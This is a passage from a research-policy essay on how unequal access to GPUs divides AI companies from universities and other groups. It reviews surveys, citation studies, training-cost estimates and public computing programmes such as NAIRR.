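The survey's best-known finding is how unequal access to GPUs was. Of the 229 people who gave a number, 15 had more than 100 GPUs each, and together they had about 86 per cent of all the GPUs reported. That share would have been quite different if a handful of them had ignored the email, since the highest answer alone, 3,000 GPUs, makes up more than a quarter of the total of about 11,200. The finding that 62 per cent had fewer than eight GPUs is much more robust, because no single answer can change it much.

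Lee and colleagues also asked how many GPUs were available to each person, not how many each owned, so two people who shared a cluster could both report all of its GPUs. Faster and slower GPUs also counted the same.

The survey found no statistically significant difference in GPU numbers between industry and academia. Researchers at large companies reported more GPUs, but answers varied too much within each group for the difference to be significant in a sample of this size. The NeurIPS comparison is consistent with this, since a few extremely well-equipped teams can raise industry's average while many company researchers have ordinary resources.

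Khandelwal and colleagues found that 85 per cent of their respondents had no budget for cloud computing. This partly reflects the high price of renting, not just a lack of money. They estimate that a university can buy a machine with eight A100s for less than $200,000, while reserving the equivalent from Amazon for five years would cost about $650,000. Academics mostly use what their institution owns, which can be inadequate. Some waited two or three days for a GPU, and 41 per cent said their cluster couldn't run one job across several machines.

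Four A100s running at their full 16-bit speed for a week could do at most

4 × (312 × 10^12 FLOP/s) × 604,800 seconds ≈ 7.5 × 10^20 FLOP

The estimate for Grok 4 is more than 600,000 times as large. Even if the survey missed the best-equipped tenth of academics, and each of them had a hundred times as much compute, the gap with the largest companies would still be enormous.

### Start-ups, non-profits and other countries

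All these studies compare companies with universities, so they reveal little about anyone else. A count that puts 90 per cent of models under "industry" groups a ten-person start-up with Google. Ahmed and Wahed counted companies outside the Fortune Global 500 separately and found that these companies gained 16 papers per conference per year, but attribute the rise to firms such as Nvidia, Baidu, Uber and SenseTime, which are not typical small businesses.

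Lee and colleagues provide the best evidence on small companies. Researchers at these companies reported some of the lowest GPU counts but had the least trouble running the experiments they wanted. They may have chosen projects that suited their hardware, or built products on other companies' models. Either way, a low GPU count doesn't prove that a researcher lacks compute.

Non-profits barely appear in the surveys. Our World in Data lists them and research collectives as separate categories, so a count of universities leaves them out. Some of these groups have trained large models with public help. BigScience, for example, the largely volunteer project that built the language model BLOOM, had support from GENCI, a French public body that promotes high-performance computing.

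Evidence on the gap between countries is even patchier. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* counts 59 notable models from the United States and 35 from China in 2025, while the full text of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 50 and 30. The ratio is almost the same in both. But these figures count models, and a country's researchers could have plenty of GPUs without producing a notable model.

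Lee and colleagues received no replies from Africa, which may reflect who was on the mailing list as much as who has GPUs. The lack of data is also a problem for anyone trying to help. Individual answers to Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that access varies widely. A respondent in Oman called finding GPUs in the Middle East "challenging", while one in Switzerland expected a national project to provide 10,000 H100s for all Swiss universities. Access can also be limited in wealthy countries. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four desktop GPUs and no cluster.

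China may be an exception to the usual compute gap between companies and universities. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Chinese research organisations had trained a notable share of the large models built outside industry, helped by government-sponsored laboratories. Access to compute depends on law as well as money, since American rules require licences to export advanced chips to dozens of countries.

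### American universities in 2026

Allen and Taufer's article, published on 13 November 2026 by the Computing Community Consortium, is the most recent account of who lacks compute in the United States. It is a perspective piece that gathers existing figures, and its figures on academics' GPUs still come from a 2024 survey. Its new contribution is about money, which determines how much hardware a department can buy.

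Among 57 American departments that grant PhDs, median spending on computing research rose by about half between 2020 and 2025. In the latest year, most of the growth went to the richest departments. Spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles hardly changed. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, so flat spending is a cut in real terms. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic research, kept its total funding steady in the 2025 fiscal year but made about 20 per cent fewer new grants. It funded 19 per cent of proposals, down from 26 per cent.

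Location matters too. Allen and Taufer compared 146 universities in the top category for research activity, known as R1. Median spending on computing research was $6.1 million in states that qualify for a federal programme to make their research more competitive, and $14.9 million elsewhere. Smaller universities that mainly teach undergraduates are probably worse off, but the survey of PhD-granting departments doesn't cover them, and Allen and Taufer found little systematic data about them.

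Shared national computers are meant to narrow such gaps, yet R1 universities accounted for about 71 per cent of their users between 2014 and 2023 and about three-quarters of the computing time. R1 universities also employ many of the researchers who need a supercomputer, so these shares alone don't show that smaller institutions were shut out. A fair comparison would need the number of people at each type of institution who wanted time and didn't get it.

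### Whether the gap harms research

Together, the studies leave little doubt that a few companies have far more compute than nearly all other researchers. There is much less evidence that this makes research worse or steers it in a bad direction.

Two studies suggest that access to compute is related to what researchers work on. In the 25 largest areas of machine learning, Besiroglu and colleagues found that a 10 per cent rise in compute-related words in abstracts was associated with a 1.7 per cent fall in the share of papers written only by academics. In language modelling the fall was 2.8 per cent. The word list measures compute use only roughly, since it includes general terms such as "size", "days" and "expensive", and a correlation can't show whether academics were driven out of these topics or preferred others. Ahmed and Wahed found a similar pattern in abstracts from one AI conference,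 where large companies and top universities wrote more about GPUs, and lower-ranked universities wrote more about older methods and the cost of computation.

Academics also turned to studying models that companies had released. In 2021, 65 NeurIPS papers, about 3 per cent of the total, studied or experimented on Google's language model BERT, more than three times as many as in 2019. This made academics dependent on what companies chose to publish, but it also produced independent research on how an influential model worked.

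The clearest example of possible harm from a lack of compute is the delay in testing claims about CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that learned from images paired with captions. Researchers attributed its strong performance to its training objective, but later controlled experiments showed that they had given the objective too much credit. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that the delay led the field to settle on one approach too early, and that university groups would be well suited to run such experiments if they had the hardware. Their argument is plausible but rests on a single case. Lee and colleagues found that 34 per cent of their respondents often or always lacked the resources to reproduce an earlier result, and that students were significantly worse off than researchers at large companies.

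Unequal access to compute may also make research less open. Besiroglu and colleagues checked 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models. About 81 per cent of the all-academic teams released their code, and a statistical model puts the figure for all-industry teams at about 49 per cent. The sample is small, and the difference probably comes more from commercial secrecy than from compute. Still, the teams that can run the largest experiments are also less likely to let others check them.

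Some evidence on research quality weakens the claim of harm. The Stanford report that credits industry with nearly 90 per cent of notable models in 2024 also finds that academia leads in highly cited research. China produced 33 of the world's 100 most-cited AI papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024, although the United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips in 2022. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and Chinese companies had other ways to get compute, but both results would be unexpected if influence depended mainly on owning the most chips.

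Ahmed and Wahed wrote in 2020 that there was no concrete evidence of how industry's growing presence would affect the future of AI. Six years later, Allen and Taufer still treat the effect on research as an open question and propose surveys, interviews and workshops to investigate it. Those would mostly collect more opinions from people who feel short of compute. The national computing programmes would allow a stronger test because they review their largest requests competitively. Researchers could compare applicants who narrowly won computing time with those who narrowly missed it, looking at what each group went on to study and how well the work held up.

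## Judging research without judging it by its compute

Critics of judging research by its compute argue that because compute is easy to count, reviewers, funders, reporters and officials come to treat it as a sign of serious work. Groups with little compute then see their research discounted, or move to questions that need less of it. As a result, fewer people can check the largest companies' claims, and fewer ideas get studied. The evidence is much better for some steps of this argument than for others.

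SemiAnalysis popularised the argument's vocabulary in its August 2023 article *Google Gemini Eats the World*. It called a handful of companies with more than 20,000 of Nvidia's A100 or H100 chips "GPU-rich". It called start-ups and open-source researchers "GPU-poor", and said they were putting great effort into work that didn't matter, such as fine-tuning small models to climb flawed leaderboards. Some of that criticism of the work was fair, but the labels classify people by their hardware, regardless of what they do with it.

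Gaël Varoquaux, Sasha Luccioni and Meredith Whittaker criticised the assumption behind such labels in a 2024 paper on the idea that bigger is better. As *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) summarises their case, scale doesn't fully explain why AI systems have improved, many valuable applications don't need it, and pursuing it can distort research priorities and concentrate decisions in a few hands.

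### Whether reviewers and funders reward scale

The most direct evidence about reviewers comes from the 2021 survey of language researchers by Lee and colleagues. About 30 per cent of the 312 respondents said that in the past three years a reviewer had asked them for experiments they couldn't afford, and 77 said it had happened more than once. Two-thirds of those who judged the criticism called it unjustified. But respondents were judging criticism of their own work, and the survey was voluntary. A request for another experiment also doesn't mean the paper was rejected. When asked whether the community would have valued their work more if they had had more compute, 34 per cent said often or always and 31 per cent said rarely or never.

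*Position* (2026) argues that ideas should be at the centre of machine-learning research. It says that conferences create "a resource threshold for legitimacy" when they expect large experiments by default, and that this works against researchers in the Global South and at teaching institutions. It doesn't measure how often this happens.

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) came closer to a measurement in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, comparing accepted papers with 613 rejected or withdrawn ones at ICLR, the only conference they studied that publishes its rejections. On average the rejected papers had used fewer GPUs and had smaller teams, but the distributions for the two groups were very similar. The paper concludes that more GPU power brings a higher likelihood of publication at top conferences, which is a stronger claim than this result supports.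 Even a clear gap would have been hard to interpret, because teams with more GPUs may also have more experience and more time. The comparison also leaves out everyone who never submitted a paper because they couldn't run the experiments.

Hao and colleagues found that the median accepted paper on large general-purpose models used four GPUs. A few enormous projects raised the mean to 46. The typical academic surveyed by Khandelwal and colleagues could also use four GPUs at a time.

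Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, compared the computing power reported in accepted papers with the citations and awards those papers received. They collected 13,921 papers from three leading language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025 and extracted the GPUs each paper reported. They measured computing power by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak 16-bit speed, using the largest setup in each paper. Only 5,360 papers gave both the type and number of chips, so the results apply to those. Among the papers of 2020 to 2023, the fifth with the most powerful hardware had between 84 and 90 per cent of all the reported computing power each year, but only 27 to 32 per cent of the citations and 20 to 33 per cent of the awards, compared with the 20 per cent of each it would get if there were no relation.

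Chen and colleagues then compared papers of the same year, conference and topic, adjusting for team size. Papers with ten times the hardware ranked about 3.5 percentile points higher in citations. Adding hardware to the statistical model explained less than half a percentage point more of the variation in citations. Papers with ten times as many GPUs had 1.7 times the odds of an award, but total computing power was not reliably linked to awards. Award committees may slightly favor bigger experiments, or stronger groups may have more GPUs. Chen and colleagues warn that their figures describe associations, not causes.

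Neither study supports the claim that reviewers rank papers by compute, but both are consistent with the milder claim that the compute needed to publish is rising for everybody. In the papers that Chen and colleagues could measure, median computing power rose from 91 trillion FLOP/s in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, equal to the top speed of four A100s. A group still using one older card now has far less computing power than the typical published paper used, though it may never have received a hostile review.

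There is even less evidence about funders. Allen and Taufer describe universities treating grant income as a mark of research excellence, which favours expensive work, but they say this comes from their own experience. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) predicts that the problem will get worse as researchers hand more work to AI systems that produce more results the more compute they use. Two equally able people with unequal budgets would produce unequal bodies of work, and committees would "reward the budget" while believing they were rewarding the person. This is a reasonable inference from how such systems behave, but it is still a forecast. A simple direct test would be to send funders or reviewers the same proposal with different compute budgets and compare the scores, but none of these studies did that.

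The best-known example in news coverage is DeepSeek-V3. The $5.6 million reported for its training run drew attention because it was small, but reporters were still judging the model by its training cost.

### How groups without compute adapt

There is stronger evidence that a lack of compute changes what people study. Julian Togelius and Georgios Yannakakis, two professors who work on AI for video games, begin their survival guide for colleagues, *Choose Your Weapon* (2023), by conceding that scaling works and that universities can't compete at it. They cite an agent that OpenAI trained to make a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft. The training run used 720 GPUs for nine days and cost, by their estimate, a few hundred thousand dollars. A university group with $50,000 for cloud computing couldn't pay for that run, let alone the months of failed attempts that usually come before one that works.

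More money for GPUs would solve only part of the problem. A PhD student needs several first-author papers within a few years, while a large project may keep a whole team busy for a year or more and have only one first author. Such a project also needs software engineers whose work wouldn't count as research.

Their alternatives include testing an idea on a toy problem, analysing models that companies have released, building small models for phones and other devices, and working in fields that companies ignore. Each has drawbacks. A toy problem can demonstrate a method as well as a realistic one, but it attracts less press coverage and perhaps less funding, because people take a demonstration on a real car more seriously than one on a toy car. Papers in niche fields are harder to get into the main conferences. Using a released model saves the cost of training but limits researchers to questions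 they can study with that model.

Changing the question can lead to useful research. The two professors spent years on software that generates game levels, an obscure topic when they started. It later became useful for training reinforcement-learning systems that cope with new situations. They also point out that deep learning exists because a few researchers kept working on neural networks when theory suggested the networks were a dead end. A company that has to justify each large training run is less likely to support that kind of stubbornness.

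Hooker had made a deeper version of this point in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), arguing that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks were her main example. Researchers had the essential algorithms decades before 2012, but the networks needed vast numbers of simple calculations in parallel, which ordinary processors did slowly. GPUs, designed for video games, happened to do them well. Hooker worried that chips specialized for today's neural networks would make anything else even more expensive to try.

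If she is right, judging research by FLOP favours not only rich groups but also methods that can use up a lot of FLOP on current chips. An approach that runs badly on a GPU will look unpromising at any budget, and counting its operations won't show why. Nobody can say how many good ideas lost this lottery, since most of the losers went untested. Sutton's view in *The Bitter Lesson*, that methods able to use more computation win in the end, might also partly describe which methods the hardware suited.

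*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that researchers may keep their formal academic freedom and still be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about the strongest systems, including systems that governments rely on. The slow correction of the claims about CLIP is an example. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the stronger claim that institutions without large-scale compute are "effectively excluded from the frontier" and that participation in elite conferences now closely follows access to hardware. It supports this by citing other work, not with its own measurements.

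The counts by Hao and colleagues are evidence against the claim that academics are excluded from AI conferences. Of the papers on large general-purpose models that they found, 4,851 had a senior author at one of 611 academic institutions, and 1,425 had one at a company. The counts are more consistent with academics being excluded from work at the frontier. Only about 13 per cent of the papers studied pre-training, and those used significantly more GPUs than the rest. Nearly half concerned inference. Very little published work examines pre-training, the stage at which companies spend the most compute on a single model and disclose the least.

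### Gains from scale, open models and legal exemptions

Defenders of scale reply that large runs produced most of the gains, and the critics accept much of this. *Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) coined "Red AI" for research that gets better results by using massive computing power. It called such work valuable and said it still produces gains, though at a falling rate, but objected that it had become too dominant. In a sample of 60 papers from three conferences, between 75 and 90 per cent at each aimed to improve accuracy, while at the two more experimental conferences only 10 and 20 per cent claimed a gain in efficiency.

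Scale also gives reviewers a legitimate reason to ask for bigger experiments. The Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM network widened with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, so a reviewer who saw only a small experiment would have underestimated the better method. On the other hand, modest experiments have repeatedly shown companies how to spend their large budgets, as the original Transformer and DeepMind's Chinchilla rule did. (Both came from Google companies, so they are evidence for small experiments more than for small groups.)

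A second reply is that small groups no longer need to train strong models to study them. Hao and colleagues found that researchers most often used Meta's Llama models, whose parameters anyone can download. Khandelwal and colleagues found that between 70 and 80 per cent of the academics they surveyed used their GPUs for tasks such as fine-tuning, inference or training small models, and 57 per cent used them to analyse models. This answers the objection about scrutiny only for finished models, because testing why a model turned out as it did requires training variants with different data or methods. Researchers are also limited to what companies choose to release. Besiroglu and colleagues add that a company can influence what academics work on by releasing a model, since people tend to study the tools they have. Researchers who use a model through a paid online service have even less access,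 because they can't look inside it.

The third reply concerns the law. Legal thresholds spare small groups by design, and they do so with a wide margin. Eight H100s running at full 16-bit speed for 30 days would perform

8 × (989 × 10^12 FLOP/s) × (2.6 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 2 × 10^22 FLOP

which is a fifth of the figure the EU uses as a guide to what counts as a general-purpose model and one five-hundredth of its threshold for systemic risk. Only MIRI's draft treaty, with its limit of 10^22, could reach a university run of this size. So the charge of marginalisation doesn't apply to these laws as far as their duties go, since a compute threshold burdens the groups above it. An exemption doesn't make anyone read a small group's papers, however, and officials who learn about AI mainly through models above a threshold may hear little about work done below it.

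### What scale a claim needs

A reviewer can ask what scale a paper's claim requires. A claim to have built the best model in the world requires a full-sized model. A claim about how strong models behave requires access to a strong model but no training. A claim that one training method beats another requires running both methods side by side, at enough sizes to show whether the gap grows or shrinks with scale.

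Khandelwal and colleagues provide the figures for such a judgement on academic hardware. They timed several training steps for models on different GPUs, then multiplied the time per step by the number of steps in the original training recipe. The table gives their best times, in days, for Pythia, a family of open language models released in many sizes for research.

| Parameters | 4 RTX 3090s (desktop cards) | 4 A100s | 8 A100s | 8 H100s |
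|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 410 million | 35 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 77 | 18 | 9 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 485 | 71 | 35 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 170 | 77 | 32 |

With ordinary software settings, the billion-parameter model would take 41 days to train on four A100s. Khandelwal and colleagues cut this to 18 by turning on faster versions of the basic calculations and searching through up to 22 combinations of memory-saving techniques. These techniques normally slow training, for example by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them for the backward pass. But the memory they free lets the GPU process more text at once, which can more than make up for the lost time. The search takes a few hours and, across the Pythia models, made training more than four times as fast on average. With two or more GPUs, it also made every combination of model and hardware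 they tried feasible, when 9 of 20 had been impossible with ordinary settings.

The 18-day estimate looks optimistic. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the usual formula gives 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP for the billion-parameter version. Four A100s at peak speed could do 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP in 18 days, so the estimate implies 93 per cent utilisation. The original run used 64 GPUs for three days, at about 35 per cent utilisation. Khandelwal and colleagues timed only a few steps on random data, and acknowledge that a real run would have some overhead. At half of peak speed, the four A100s would take about 33 days.

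Suppose a university group with four A100s claims that a new way of ordering training text lowers the loss, and a reviewer asks for a test on a model of about seven billion parameters. The group would need two runs, one with the new method and one without, which would take 340 days by the table, or about 460 at half of peak speed. The same pair of runs at each of the three smallest sizes would take 66 days by the table, or about 105 at half speed. Those six runs would also be more informative than the reviewer's two, because they would show how the effect changes with size. The trend might not continue to seven billion parameters, but the group could say so in the paper.

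Testing the claim doesn't require even 105 days. Pythia's recipe uses 300 tokens per parameter, while DeepMind's Chinchilla rule suggests about 20. At that lower ratio, a billion-parameter model takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or a little over two days on four A100s at half speed, and a three-billion-parameter model takes about three weeks. The full recipe is necessary to reproduce Pythia, but a comparison of two ways of ordering text needs it only if the claim is about heavily trained models.

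Hardware prices set another limit. Khandelwal and colleagues' "$100K or 100 Days" compares training the billion-parameter model on four H100s, which cost $130,000 and would take eight days, with training it on two desktop cards, which cost $4,000 and would take 108. A patient group with very little money can therefore still study some questions if it needs only one training run, but most research needs many.

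*A Frugal AI Framework for India* draws on the paper by Varoquaux and colleagues for the rule that reviewers should not request experiments that cost more than the ones already done. Taken literally, this would also protect a paper that claims far more than its experiments support, but a reviewer can ask for the claim to be narrowed, which requires no compute. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, 84 per cent of respondents wanted reviewers to explain what any extra experiment would prove, which would prevent many careless requests. About 90 per cent would consider submitting to a separate track for work on efficient methods, and EMNLP, one of the main natural language processing conferences, created such a track in 2022.

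### Equal budgets and reported budgets

When a paper says that a new method is better than an old one, the new method has often had more compute. Schwartz and colleagues describe the cost of a result as

cost ∝ E × D × H

where E is the cost of processing one example, D is the number of training examples and H is the number of times the researchers train the model while looking for good settings. Suppose a new method costs twice as much per example as the old one, and its inventors try 100 settings for it but only 10 for the old one. With the same data, the new method has had 2 × 100 = 200 units of compute and the old one 10. For a fair comparison, they should let the old method try 200 settings.

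Tuning an older method thoroughly can overturn a result. Schwartz and colleagues cite DeepMind researchers who tried 1,500 settings for an LSTM, by then an old design, and found that it could match the best language models of the time. Tuning every rival that thoroughly would have been too expensive for almost anyone, but small groups can give all the methods the same lower budget. Because the winner may change with the budget, it is best to report a curve of results at several budgets rather than a single score, as Schwartz and colleagues recommend.

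A comparison like this still counts compute, but as a measure of the resources used to get a result, not of the result's quality. Schwartz and colleagues considered several ways to measure those resources. Carbon emissions depend on the local electricity supply, running time and electricity use depend on the hardware, and the number of parameters doesn't show how much computation each one is used for. They chose the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which is comparable between laboratories, though it ignores memory and can vary with how well the program is written. These gaps matter for small groups. Khandelwal and colleagues found that estimates based on FLOP and the chip's rated speed were too low by a factor of about six for training time under ordinary settings. A useful budget statement would therefore give the type and number of GPUs and the hours used as well as the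 FLOP.

Few papers include all that. Hao and colleagues used software to extract the number of GPUs from papers and found it in about one in six. The true share is probably higher, because in a sample of 312 papers the software found the number in 116 and human readers found it in 172. Reporting is improving. In the conferences that Chen and colleagues studied, the share of papers giving both the type and number of GPUs rose from about 15 per cent in 2020 to 49 per cent in 2025. But when they manually checked 240 papers that reported their GPUs, only 92 gave any indication of how much the GPUs had been used, such as hours.

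Even a reported number may cover only part of the work. Hao and colleagues asked authors about their compute and compared the answers with 140 papers. In 46 per cent of cases, the authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated, and in 15 per cent fewer. Some had left out experiments that didn't make it into the final version. These experiments are the H in the formula, so a reader who sees only the last run may think a method took much less compute to develop than it did. Conferences can improve this by requiring a statement on compute. Hao and colleagues found that those that did tended to have better reporting.

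### Public computing

Funders can also give researchers compute directly. The main American attempt is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation started as a pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies and companies that contribute computing time, models and other resources. Applicants send a short proposal explaining their project and what it needs, and successful applicants receive access to these resources, not cash. At launch, the foundation gave priority to work on safe and trustworthy AI and to uses in health care and the environment.

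The pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. The figure doesn't show how much compute each team received, how many applicants the pilot turned away, or how many of the 900 could have managed without it. ACCESS, an older national programme, sorts requests by size. It approves small ones quickly, which suits a first project, and sends large ones to competitive review. The foundation's award for ACCESS ends in 2027.

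In September 2026 the foundation awarded $35 million for a NAIRR operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center leads with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre is now working out how a permanent NAIRR should run and, presumably, how it will choose projects. If it ranks applicants by their record with large models, it will favour groups that already have compute. A newcomer with a good small experiment would have a better chance if the centre asked what compute the research question needs.

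Small experiments are also cheap enough to fund in large numbers. Khandelwal and colleagues put the hardware cost of training a billion-parameter Pythia model once at about $800 on A100s, if the machine stays in use for five years. Giving 900 teams one such run each would cost about $720,000, or perhaps twice that if the real training time is nearer 33 days than 18, plus electricity and staff. A public programme of this size could pay for thousands of controlled comparisons of the kind that took years to appear for CLIP, though it could not give 900 teams a run like GPT-4's.

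Besiroglu and colleagues would direct public compute towards work that companies are likely to neglect, such as examining how large models work, making them safer, building models for neglected diseases or less widely spoken languages, and trying risky ideas. Togelius and Yannakakis similarly ask universities to stop requiring grant income for hiring and promotion and to reward people who try something difficult and fail. Otherwise a young researcher who receives free GPU time still has good reason to spend it on a safe paper about a popular topic.
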